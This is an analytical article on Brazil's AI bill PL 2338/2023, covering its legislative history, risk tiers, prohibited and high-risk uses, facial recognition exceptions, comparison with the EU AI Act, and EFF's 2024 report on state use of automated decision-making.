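# Veridiana Alimonti and EFF on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

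## The bill's path through Congress and Alimonti's work on AI

PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") is a bill for a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to people, prohibit some uses, put extra duties on others and give rights to the people affected. It also contains copyright rules. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, has had it since March 2025. As of early December 2026, the Chamber has not voted on it, and Brazil still has no general AI law.

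Veridiana Alimonti works on Latin American policy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. In October 2024, while the bill was still in a Senate committee, EFF published a long report that Alimonti wrote with Rafaela Cavalcanti de Alcântara on how Latin American governments may use AI to make decisions about people. Alimonti and EFF have no known public comments that name PL 2338/2023, so the report is the best available evidence of what they would ask of such a law.

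### From PL 21/2020 to the Senate vote

The Chamber had already passed its own AI bill in 2021, PL 21/2020, by deputy Eduardo Bismarck. Civil society organisations and legal scholars thought it protected fundamental rights too weakly, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison of the Brazilian and European rules by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. Another law firm, BMA, noted that critics also objected to the Chamber's haste and to the lack of hearings or public consultations.

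The Senate shared some of these doubts, and on 30 March 2022 it created a committee of jurists to draft a new bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal of Justice, chaired the committee, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. The new bill was to replace PL 21/2020 and two other pending bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021 (Senado Federal, 2022). The jurists had 120 days but took until December to deliver a report and the text that became PL 2338 (The Brazilian Report). Pacheco introduced it on 3 May 2023 (AGORA, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023).

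A temporary Senate committee on AI, created on 15 August 2023, then took up the bill along with many others. In a report hosted by the legal news site Migalhas, the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, lists among them bills on AI imitations of dead people's voices and images, misleading AI advertising, and heavier sentences for crimes against a person's honour.

The committee was supposed to vote in July 2024, but its chair, Senator Carlos Viana, postponed the vote. The Rights on the Net Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede), a network of more than 50 academic and civil society organisations, blamed lobbying. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reports on a letter in which the coalition complained that private-sector speakers at the latest hearings kept insisting that regulation would impede innovation and raise costs for start-ups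 and smaller firms, an argument it called fallacious. The letter is good evidence that companies pressed hard against the bill, but weaker evidence that they caused the delay, because the coalition had its own demands on matters such as facial recognition and the formal decision to postpone was Viana's.

On 28 November, Gomes presented a revised text and the vote was given a new date, Brasil de Fato reported. He described the text as a balance between fundamental rights and the conditions for technological development. The clearest example of how that balance was struck is that the text that finally passed no longer counted as high risk the recommendation algorithms that choose what social media users see.

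The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024). In the Senado Federal (2024) record of that day's meeting, the chair thanks Pacheco for stepping in personally several times to find a consensus. The consensus was a deal among the party blocs. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the bill had attracted almost 200 amendments and that the committee approved it after the deal by symbolic vote, meaning without a roll call. Because there is no list of names, it is hard to know how strong the committee's agreement was. The full Senate passed the bill five days later under an urgency procedure, though some senators were still trying to change it that day. The Senado Federal's procedural record shows amendments numbered as high as 244 and a request from the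 leadership of Gomes's Liberal Party for a separate vote on one of them.

### Two years in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. Under Brazil's constitution, the bill returns to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, and the Senate decides whether to accept the changes. The Chamber's leaders have therefore had good reason to reach agreement with the senators before calling a vote.

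A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, which the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has catalogued. Regional seminars followed, and Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised one held in Fortaleza on 24 November. The complaint made about PL 21/2020, that there had been no consultation, therefore does not apply to this bill. Critics instead complained of secrecy, because the Chamber's rapporteur, deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not released a draft. Without one, people who had spoken at the hearings could not see how he had used what they told him, which limited the hearings' usefulness. On 10 December 2025, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the Rights on the Net Coalition published an open letter, which appears in Transparência Brasil's *Urgency of transparency and greater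 participation of civil society* (2025). It asked Ribeiro to publish his text and to leave time for outsiders to study how it differed from the Senate's.

Six months later, on 9 June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had postponed the vote because the Chamber was still drafting the text and needed to talk to the Senate first. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* gives the same account and identifies the unfinished text as Ribeiro's report. By 1 October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress was also considering PL 846/2026, a separate bill on AI governance in the public sector, which is closer to EFF's subject than most of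 PL 2338 is.

Ribeiro has since indicated a direction, in remarks at a business conference in Brasília on 11 November that Borges (2026) covered in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*. He argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep pace with cycles of innovation, so governance models need flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates. He also said that people must not delegate their responsibilities to machines, and cited AI company leaders who worry about losing control of their systems. In his view, lawmakers have no consolidated models to follow. Presumably he meant that no such law has been in operation for long, since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. He gave neither a text nor a date for the vote. "Flexible" could mean several things, but one natural reading is that the statute would specify less and regulators would fill in more later. If so, a Chamber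 text might be less detailed than the Senate text in the places where affected people would most want firm rules.

The Chamber has little time left to vote on the AI bill this year. President Lula won another term in October 2026, and Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*, describes the Congress elected alongside him as further to the right. On 12 November, Verenicz reported that the government was concentrating on betting, a debt-renegotiation programme and the regulation of large technology companies. A week later, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) listed the AI bill among the government's year-end priorities and reported that it still awaited a vote in the Chamber. Fontes (2026), in *Governo ainda tem 8 projetos econômicos para aprovar até dezembro*, noted that by 25 November less than a month of sittings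 remained before the recess.

On 3 December the Chamber passed a different digital bill, which is easily confused with PL 2338. Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, describes its rules on market competition, which would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. As of 5 December, there was no news of a vote on PL 2338 or of a published Chamber text. For now the Senate text is the only version that either house has adopted. PL 2338 can survive the change of Congress because the Chamber's standing rules exempt Senate bills from the general shelving at the end of a legislature. JOTA, a news service that covers Brazilian law and politics, forecasts in *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) that AI regulation will return to the government's agenda in Lula's next term, and treats passing a legal framework as a challenge.

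### The 2024 report and the law behind it

In *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations*, Alimonti and Alcântara (2024) examine what human rights law already requires of Latin American states that use algorithms to help make decisions about people. They were responding to two trends. Governments adopt these systems with little openness or public participation, so the people affected cannot find out which political choices the software contains or why it treats them as it does. State bodies also introduce the systems without the procedures and institutions that would protect rights, from the first decision on whether to use a system to later checks on its effects. In its post launching the report, EFF gave the Brazilian example of Córtex, a surveillance system that cross-references many state databases under what EFF called poor controls.

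The report's definitions determine what it covers. "State use" includes use by every branch and level of government, and by private firms acting on a state body's behalf. An "AI/ADM system" (ADM stands for automated decision-making) is any computer-run algorithm used in making decisions, whether or not it involves machine learning. A "rights-affecting determination" is one that may affect the recognition, enjoyment or exercise of human rights, such as choosing who receives a benefit, rating a defendant's risk or predicting where crime will happen. The report therefore covers a simple formula that ranks families for social assistance as well as a face recognition model, but not a private employer's hiring software.

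This last limit matters a good deal for any comparison with PL 2338, which covers private companies as well as the state. Alimonti and Alcântara also leave out the rights to work and education, environmental questions, the specific guarantees for migrants, and ownership of technological infrastructure, and they cover children's rights only in part. The Senate text includes protections for workers, for which the 2024 report has no worked-out standard.

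The two authors drew on the Inter-American human rights system, which consists of treaties among states of the Americas, a Commission that monitors them and a Court that rules on violations. They read the Court's judgments and advisory opinions and the reports of the Commission and its special rapporteurs, and collected the passages they relied on in an appendix. The first four chapters each summarise the standards on a topic and then list "implications" for government algorithms. The fifth turns these into an operational framework for public bodies, from defining the problem a system is meant to solve to monitoring its results.

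The central treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights, dates from 1969 and has no provision on algorithms. It requires states to give people due process, which EFF interprets as requiring meaningful human review of automated decisions. That interpretation seems persuasive, but a government could accept the duty to provide due process and still dispute that it requires human review.

Brazil's treaty duties bind it whatever happens to the bill. It joined the American Convention in 1992 and the Protocol of San Salvador, which covers economic, social and cultural rights, in 1996, and accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1998. Article 1 of the Convention requires states to respect the listed rights and ensure that everyone can exercise them without discrimination. Article 2 requires them to bring their domestic law into line, and Article 68 requires them to comply with the Court's rulings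 against them. A judgment against Colombia or Chile does not directly bind Brazil, but Alimonti and Alcântara stress that the Court's interpretation must inform the conduct of every state in the Convention. Since 2008, Brazil's Supreme Court has ranked human rights treaties of this kind above ordinary legislation but below the constitution.

A Brazilian police force or welfare agency that uses an algorithm thus already has duties under the Convention. If it limits someone's rights, the limit needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate, meaning that its harm must not outweigh its benefit. PL 2338 could not weaken these duties, since it would be an ordinary law, but it could give people a quicker way to enforce them through a regulator, documentation duties and fines. A person who relies on the Convention alone must normally exhaust the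 Brazilian courts before petitioning the Commission, and only the Commission or a state can then bring the case before the Court. The requirement of a basis in law also matters for Ribeiro's flexible mechanisms, because the more a statute leaves to later regulation, the easier it is to dispute whether the law itself authorises a given intrusion.

### EFF's comments on AI in Brazil

EFF has followed AI in Brazil without addressing the bill. Neither its October 2024 launch post nor its review of 2024 in Latin America mentions PL 2338, although the Senate passed the bill that year. In the review, EFF instead discussed the Brazilian government's AI Plan for 2024–2028, which includes a "predict and protect" system to assess the paths of school and university students. EFF saw possible benefits in such projects but warned about the volume of personal data they may process and cross-reference, bias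 in risk assessment, and the assumption that automation can replace human contact between a government and its population. It also found that the Brazilian AI Observatory, launched in 2024 as a public source of data on AI adoption, still lacked detailed information about the systems that government bodies use.

In its 2023 review, EFF covered the use of location-tracking software by Brazilian intelligence forces, after a Federal Police investigation led to 25 search warrants and the arrest of two officials. EFF says it has used the 2024 report to strengthen ties with the Public Defender's Office of the state of São Paulo, aiming to help such bodies oversee government algorithms and adopt their own carefully.

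## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk

The Senate text divides AI systems into three groups. It prohibits those of excessive risk, allows high-risk systems under additional duties, and leaves the rest to general rules, such as an affected person's right to know that they are dealing with AI. Gomes explained many of the choices behind this scheme in *Complementação de Voto*, the report that accompanied his revised text of late November 2024. Senators changed parts of that text before the vote, but the articles from 15 onwards appear below as they stood in Gomes's version.

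### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 describes a preliminary assessment, in which a company or public body determines the risk class of its own system before putting it on the market or into use. The assessment is voluntary, except for developers of generative and general-purpose AI, according to the legal research service DataGuidance's report on the version the committee approved. The bill as introduced in 2023, which AGORA has in English, required every provider to assess its system and keep a record if it concluded that the system was not high risk. Gomes thought the procedure was important for sorting systems by risk, so he rejected an amendment to delete it. But he partly accepted another amendment, from Senator Mara Gabrilli, and changed the duty into a good practice encouraged by rewards such as priority in conformity assessments.

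A system with a listed use is high risk even if no one does the assessment. The ANPD, the data protection authority that would coordinate oversight, could demand an assessment or reclassify a system after hearing the company's side, but only if it knew the system existed.

In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for the Chamber's committee, the Rights on the Net Coalition asks for the assessment to be compulsory again. It points out that Article 1 already exempts research and testing before a product's launch, so a check at launch could not delay research. The coalition would let regulators simplify or waive the check for small firms. This position seems right, because a simplified self-assessment should cost little and a firm can hardly comply with high-risk duties it does not know it has.

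### Prohibited uses

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of:

- systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that damage health, safety or other fundamental rights;
- systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same end;
- systems meant to assess someone's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk that they will commit a crime or reoffend;
- systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
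- universal scoring of people by public authorities for access to goods, services and policies, if it is "illegitimate or disproportionate";
- autonomous weapons;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with broad exceptions.

The first four bans depend on the system's purpose. Gomes's November text banned systems that make child abuse material possible, regardless of what their makers intended, but the version that reached the Chamber applies the purpose requirement to this ban. The Rights on the Net Coalition objects that a tool capable of producing such material would be lawful as long as nobody had built it for that. Article 13 reduces the problem by requiring developers to take measures against prohibited uses, but a prosecutor or regulator would still have to argue about the makers' intentions.

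Article 1 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would presumably apply to the police but not to the armed forces.

### High-risk uses and who can change the list

Article 14 lists twelve kinds of high-risk use:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure
- student admission, assessment and monitoring
- hiring and the management of workers
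- access to essential services and benefits
- the ranking of emergency calls
- help for judges in establishing facts and applying the law
- autonomous vehicles
- medical diagnosis and procedures
- police analysis of large sets of crime data
- profiling and the weighing of evidence in administrative investigations
- emotion recognition
- border control

Several entries apply only under certain conditions. Medical systems, for example, count only if they pose a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. The November text also exempted any system that performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the result.

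One entry on the high-risk list is hard to reconcile with the prohibitions. Article 13 bans judging a person's likelihood of offending from their traits or past behaviour, but Article 14 allows administrative authorities to profile individuals to predict offences, subject to high-risk duties. An agency could describe much the same software as falling under either article. The Rights on the Net Coalition wants to ban such profiling, along with emotion recognition. It also wants to return credit scoring to the high-risk list, where the 2023 bill had placed it, because biased scores can deny people credit and, as a result, other rights.

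Article 15 lets the SIA, the network of regulators that the bill would create, add uses to the high-risk list. A new entry must meet at least one of several criteria, such as discriminatory bias, harm that is hard to reverse, or significant effects on a vulnerable group. The bill defines vulnerability but not "vulnerable group", and Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposes adding a definition. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before any change. Sectoral regulators, such as those for health or banking, make the final decision on technical matters in their own markets and can list uses that do not count as high risk. A company can petition them to treat its system as not high risk.

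The criteria in the 2023 bill included large-scale use, meaning how many people a system affected, over what area and for how long. Gomes removed this criterion, arguing that it would impose a heavy burden because most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. That argument doesn't apply, because the criterion did not concern training data.

### Recommendation algorithms

The November text had a thirteenth entry, for large-scale automated systems that choose and recommend online content to maximise the time people spend on a service. It covered these systems only where they could pose relevant risks to free expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. The committee's version of 5 December left it out. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes also deleted two provisions on information integrity at the opposition's request, including one that was a criterion for high risk.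 Regulators could still try to bring recommendation systems back through Article 15, perhaps by citing harm to children, but the bill would give them less support for doing so.

The case for removal is partly about free speech. If the state can supervise how platforms rank posts, it may be tempted to influence which posts people see, and Gomes had already redrafted the definition of information integrity to rule out its use for censorship. The rights in Article 6 would also be hard to apply to social media feeds. The article gives people affected by high-risk AI the right to an explanation and a human review of its decisions and recommendations, which makes sense for a refused benefit, but a feed makes recommendations constantly.

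The Rights on the Net Coalition opposes removing these systems from the list. It cites research on the poor performance of automated moderation in some languages, algorithmic discrimination and effects on behaviour, and says that children and older people especially need protection. It denies that listing these systems would amount to regulating platforms. The risks are serious enough to justify an impact assessment, but the individual rights in Article 6 are poorly suited to feeds. A separate set of duties for feeds would have been better than either listing them or leaving them out of the bill. The 2024 EFF report covers only state use, so it gives no guidance on this question.

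### Duties and the algorithmic impact assessment

Article 18 of the November text divides the duties for high-risk systems between developers and deployers. Deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own name, must document the system's life cycle, test its reliability, monitor its results for discrimination and record how much humans supervised it. Developers must test for safety, keep records that deployers can rely on and provide what people need to interpret the results. Both must act against bias that arises from the system's use. Distributors must mainly check that a system complies before it goes on the market. A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the developer's duties.

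The main safeguard is the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of a system's likely effects on fundamental rights. Article 25 requires a developer or deployer to carry out this assessment before putting a high-risk system into circulation, and how much it must do depends on its role. The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to rights, the measures against harm and how well those measures work. Article 26 requires updates throughout the system's life, including after any significant change. If an unexpected risk appears later, whoever discovers it must tell the regulators at once and, where necessary, the people affected.

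The public would see only part of the assessment. Article 28 makes its conclusions public, subject to trade secret protection, and Article 44 puts the public documents in a database. Regulators would decide when the public can take part in an assessment, and Gomes described that participation as coming afterwards. Sectoral regulators could also relax the assessment in some cases. Data Privacy Brasil wants to remove their power to set the assessment's procedure, presumably so that a bank and a hospital have to answer the same basic questions.

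Public bodies have further duties under Article 22. They must log who used a high-risk system and why, and publish their preliminary assessments, although Article 12 leaves it unclear whether they have to make any. If an impact assessment finds risks they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce, they must stop using the system.

### EFF's test

In the framework that closes the 2024 report, EFF puts the burden of proof on the state body that wants to use an AI or automated decision-making system. The body must first define the problem and ask whether it has enough knowledge and good enough data for an automated system to help. If it doesn't, it should try something else. If it does, it must carry out a human rights impact assessment with the affected groups and independent experts before deciding whether to use the system.

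That assessment applies the Inter-American test of legal basis, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. The system must also be adequate, meaning it can achieve the aim, and it is necessary only if no less harmful measure would achieve it. The state cannot go ahead unless the system strikes a proportionate balance between the rights it advances and those it limits.

EFF gives most attention to adequacy. It considers an algorithm the wrong tool where a decision depends on human prudence, or where no measurable quantity can stand in for the goal, such as the happiness of a society. Saving money cannot be the only reason for using one. The state must also examine how the system performs in practice, including whether officials will trust its output too readily. EFF wants states to reject systems that have a record of human rights violations or that reproduce discrimination from biased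 data. It names facial recognition and predictive policing as technologies to reject.

EFF has not applied this test to PL 2338, so any comparison is an inference from its general standards. Both the bill and those standards would bar the state from disproportionate social scoring and from using people's personalities to judge whether they are likely to offend. Article 22's duty to stop using a system whose risks remain too high is also close to EFF's position.

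Article 22 concerns risk, but EFF also asks whether a system is needed. Suppose a city buys software to rank families for housing aid, and the software is fair and secure but no better than the caseworkers' existing checklist. The city could satisfy Article 22 by keeping the risks low. The software would still fail EFF's test because it limits the families' privacy for no gain. Article 3 lists proportionality among the bill's general principles, but the bill does not make public bodies prove that an ordinary high-risk system is necessary before they adopt it.

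EFF's test applies even to a simple fixed formula, which the bill may exclude because it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its results. EFF also rejects all predictive policing, but the bill's ban covers only systems that assess people, so software that forecasts where crime will happen could remain lawful.

Officials can usually find reasons why a system they want is necessary. An advantage of the bill's approach is that its published list gives them less room to argue.

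### "Predict and protect"

Brazil's AI plan includes a "predict and protect" system for students, which EFF did not ask the government to reject. The system might, for example, estimate which students are likely to drop out and send their names to the school. The two approaches would treat it differently.

Article 14 covers systems that are a determining factor in student admissions, make decisive assessments of academic progress, or monitor students for anything other than security alone. A dropout score looks like monitoring. However, Gomes wrote that he had narrowed the entry to leave room for support and administrative tasks, and a ministry could argue that giving a tutor a list of names is such a task. If a regulator agreed, the ministry would not have to carry out an impact assessment. If the score also determined who received financial aid, the system could be high risk under the separate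 entry for essential services. In that case, the ministry would have to assess the system in advance, publish the conclusions and log its use.

EFF's test would apply in either case, because the score could affect how the state treats a student. The ministry would have to identify the law that authorises it to combine the students' data. It would also have to show that the score finds students whom teachers and attendance records miss, and that a less intrusive measure, such as more counsellors, would not work as well. It would have to consult students and families too. Past dropout data may largely reflect poverty and race, so a school could treat poor students as likely failures. The system might pass the test if a flag led only to an offer of help, but it would be much harder to justify if a flag could lead to a student losing a place.

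### The EU AI Act

*100 IA*, a study by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), describes the Brazilian scheme as the EU's four risk levels reduced to three. The bill omits the EU's level for systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots. This makes little difference, because the bill gives everyone a right to know about their interactions with AI. How the bill classifies particular uses matters more.

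| Use | Senate text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a person's crimes | Prohibited, but some profiling is high risk | Prohibited if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Social scoring | Prohibited for public authorities if illegitimate or disproportionate | Prohibited for public and private bodies if it leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |
| Emotion recognition | High risk | Prohibited at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; otherwise high risk |
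| Credit scoring | Not listed | High risk, except to detect fraud |
| Recommendation algorithms | Not listed | Not listed; a separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms |

If a provider considers a listed system not to be high risk, the EU Act also requires it to document why, much as Brazil's 2023 bill did. The Brazilian text goes further on impact assessments. Its Article 25 covers developers and deployers in every sector, while the EU's fundamental rights assessment applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

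The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

### Cost and innovation

Business groups and their allies in the Senate argued that duties imposed before any harm occurs raise costs and slow innovation. Gomes accepted much of this. He presented his November text as relying more on control after the fact. He criticised the EU's approach as disproportionate and static, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. He also widened the exemptions for testing and allowed simplified rules for projects that promote research or the public interest.

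In reply, Zanatta and Rielli argue that a law of general principles, without specific rules for dangerous uses, would be ineffective, and that risk-based rules can favour small firms. The Rights on the Net Coalition accepts lighter preliminary assessments for small firms but not lighter duties for high-risk products. It argues that lighter duties would let large groups leave risky development to start-ups and buy them later. ITS Rio (2024) raised the concern that an earlier draft contained nothing to protect competition against excessive concentration.

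The objection about cost is reasonable, but the Senate had already addressed much of it by making the preliminary assessment voluntary and letting regulators relax other duties. Those concessions also have a drawback for companies, because the more the law leaves to later regulation, the longer a firm must wait to learn what it has to do. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, asks for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights.

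## Facial recognition and other remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their bodily features, usually the face, with a database. In a typical police system, software measures every face in a live camera feed and checks it against a watch list, such as a list of people with outstanding arrest warrants. If it finds a close match, it alerts an operator, who can send officers. Very few of the people it checks are on the list.

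By early 2024, almost forty Brazilian cities had begun using facial recognition for public safety, transport or border control, according to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024). Brazil has no law written specifically for police use of the technology. Its general data protection law, the LGPD, calls for a separate law on data in public security, and Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) criticizes the lack of one.

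### The ban and its four exceptions

Article 13, item VII, prohibits remote biometric identification in real time in spaces accessible to the public, and then lists four exceptions. In the November text by Gomes, where the ban was item V, they read as follows:

| Exception | Conditions | Role of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence for a criminal investigation or trial | Reasonable signs that someone took part in the offence, no other available means of proof, and not a minor offence | Must give reasoned authorisation beforehand |
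| Searching for crime victims or missing people, or responding to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical integrity | None beyond the situation itself | None specified |
| Catching someone in the act of a crime | The crime carries more than two years in prison | Police must inform the judge immediately |
| Recapturing escaped defendants, and enforcing arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders | None on the type of offence | Issued the original order, but need not approve the use of cameras |

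None of the exceptions limits how long the cameras may run, how large an area they may cover or how long police may keep the images. A separate paragraph requires use under all four exceptions to be proportionate, strictly necessary to the public interest, and subject to due process and judicial control. It also requires the responsible official to review the system's inference. Outside the first exception, nobody has to check compliance with these requirements before the cameras are turned on.

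The first exception is fairly narrow, but Brazilian law defines a "minor offence" as one with a maximum sentence of two years or less, so simple theft isn't minor and would qualify for live scanning. The third is a little odd, since recognising a face doesn't show that a crime is under way. It presumably allows police to follow a suspect from the scene through a network of cameras.

The fourth is by far the most important. Nobody knows when a wanted person will walk past a given camera, so enforcing warrants this way means scanning everyone who passes, all the time. A judge who signs a warrant decides that one person should be arrested and has no reason to consider whether a city should scan its whole population to find them. The warrant doesn't have to be for a crime, because Brazilian judges can also jail people for unpaid child support.

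The bill was stricter when Pacheco introduced it in 2023. It allowed continuous remote identification for public security only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. It had no exception for outstanding warrants, and it listed biometric identification as high-risk.

### What the ban would still stop

In the statement that Transparência Brasil published, the Rights on the Net Coalition and the campaign Get My Face Out of Your Sights (Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira) say that the exceptions cover all current uses in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution, and that no governance structure in the bill applies to those uses.

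The claim about coverage is nearly true for live cameras. Police mainly use them to look for people with warrants, which the fourth exception allows without further conditions. The second allows searches for missing people. The ban would still stop police from scanning a demonstration to list who attended, or from tracking someone unconnected to any investigation or court order. It would also apply to private companies. A shopping centre is a space accessible to the public, so a shop that used live recognition to spot people it had caught stealing would probably break the law.

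The claim about governance is overstated, at least for the November text. Article 22 of that text requires public bodies to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric systems for identification, and to follow the bill's other governance measures.

Police could still argue that the bill's drafting exempts them from these duties. According to its opening words, Article 22 concerns high-risk systems, and the only biometric systems on the high-risk list are those for recognising emotions. A police force could therefore claim that its face-matching system is neither prohibited nor high risk, and so needs no assessment. The better reading is that it does need one, because another article already requires an assessment for high-risk systems, and the sentence about biometrics would be pointless if it covered only those. But a law on police surveillance should not depend on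 a court agreeing with that inference. Adding a sentence that classes every system using an exception as high risk would settle the matter.

The Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC, a research centre on public security, examined the same provisions in May 2025. They concluded that the exceptions work as a broad authorisation, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). They want a specific national law, prior judicial authorisation, independent audits and limits on storage. Calling the exceptions an authorisation seems right, because police use of facial recognition now largely lacks a basis in law. The exceptions would supply one, so the reform could leave police in a stronger legal position than they have today.

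### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU also prohibits live remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. Its prohibition is narrower in one respect, because it covers only law enforcement. Other EU rules, including data protection law, govern private companies that identify people this way.

The EU's exceptions for police are much tighter. Police can search for a suspect or convicted person only if the offence is on a closed list, which includes terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery, and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Brazil's exception for warrants doesn't restrict the offences by list or by length of sentence. The emergency exceptions are more alike. Both texts allow searches for missing people, but the EU Act limits searches for victims to abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, while the Brazilian bill covers victims of any crime.

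The greatest difference is prior authorisation. Under Article 5, a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. The approval must respect limits of time, place and person. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. A member state's police cannot use the exceptions until the state passes a law allowing it, whereas the Brazilian exceptions would apply directly.

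Neither the EU's Article 5 nor Brazil's Article 13 prohibits retrospective searches, in which police look for a face in recorded footage. The EU treats such systems as high risk and requires police to obtain authorisation for a targeted search within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to the offence. Brazil's high-risk list has an entry for police analysis of large data sets to find patterns and behavioural profiles, but a search for one face may well fall outside it.

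This lets police easily avoid the need for a judge's authorisation. A detective who wants to use live facial recognition to find a suspect in a railway station needs prior authorisation under the first exception, but Article 13 doesn't apply if the detective waits and runs the recording through the same software. The November text doesn't define "real time", so it is unclear how long the wait must be. The EU Act's definition includes short delays to prevent this kind of evasion.

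### Errors and race

In April 2025, a camera in a public health clinic in São Paulo wrongly flagged an 80-year-old man as a wanted rapist, and police held him at a station for ten hours, according to a statement from Transparência Brasil. The camera was part of Smart Sampa, the city's surveillance network. The statement also describes a woman in Sergipe whom police stopped twice by mistake at a single event, and a public servant in Rio de Janeiro whom police took to a station during a conference on racial equality.

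Figures on how often facial recognition fails in Brazil are scarce and old. The best known come from the Security Observatories Network (Rede de Observatórios da Segurança), a group of research organisations, which reported in 2019 on a street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia. Over four days, the system there scanned about 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people, so about 96% of the alerts led to neither.

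Some of those alerts may have been correct, since a wanted person can disappear into a crowd before officers arrive. If they were all false, the system would still have been wrong about fewer than one face in a thousand. When almost nobody in a crowd is on the list, even software with a very low error rate will mostly flag the wrong people. Better software reduces the number of false alerts, but scanning more faces offsets some of that reduction.

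The network counted 151 arrests made with facial recognition between March and October 2019. It could establish the race of 42 of the people arrested, 90.5% of whom were Black. This figure alone does not prove that the software is racist, though people often cite it as proof. The sample is small, and it covers arrests, most of which may have been of the right person. If the police and courts already issue warrants disproportionately against Black Brazilians, a perfectly accurate system would reproduce the disparity. That would be a serious objection to the policy, and making the software more accurate would not resolve it.

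The coalition and the campaign argue that errors fall mainly on Black people and that error rates are higher for Black people and women, though their statement includes no error rates for Brazil. An audit could settle the question if police forces had to publish their alerts, the outcome of each and the race of the person stopped, but Article 13 does not require them to.

The two groups say Smart Sampa costs about 10 million reais a month and Bahia has spent 600 million reais since 2019. They also report that in the state of Goiás, newly opened firms without expertise won million-real contracts, usually without competitive bidding.

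### The case for police use

Supporters of police facial recognition point out that people with outstanding arrest warrants walk freely through Brazilian cities, and that no officer can memorise thousands of faces. They argue that using a camera to find a fugitive at a metro station only enforces a court's decision, and that it may also be the quickest way to find a missing child. They add that human witnesses misidentify people too, and that an officer who receives a false alert can correct it by checking the person's documents.

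Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to free police from the restrictions while the bill was in committee. His amendment 131 would have deleted the prohibition and the paragraph that set conditions on its exceptions. Amendment 132 would have exempted public bodies from the governance duties where those duties endangered public security or hampered investigative tools.

Gomes rejected both amendments. Against amendment 131, he wrote that remote biometric identification produces false positives and false negatives, mainly against already marginalised groups. His answer to amendment 132 was weaker. He said the bill dealt with AI under civil law, not criminal matters, yet Article 13 sets conditions for criminal investigations and arrests. When he rejected 131 together with an amendment on AI in the courts, he also warned that human operators may trust a system's results too much. This warning is a good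 reason to doubt his own text, in which review by an official is one of the main safeguards against a false match.

The supporters' argument is persuasive for missing people and for fugitives accused of serious violence. It is weaker for permanent scanning for anyone with a warrant, because the gain from each arrest may be small while the intrusion affects the whole city. The reply about checking documents also assumes that police treat an alert as a reason to question someone, but the ten hours spent in a São Paulo police station suggest that officers there treated it as a confirmed match.

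### The dispute with the rapporteur

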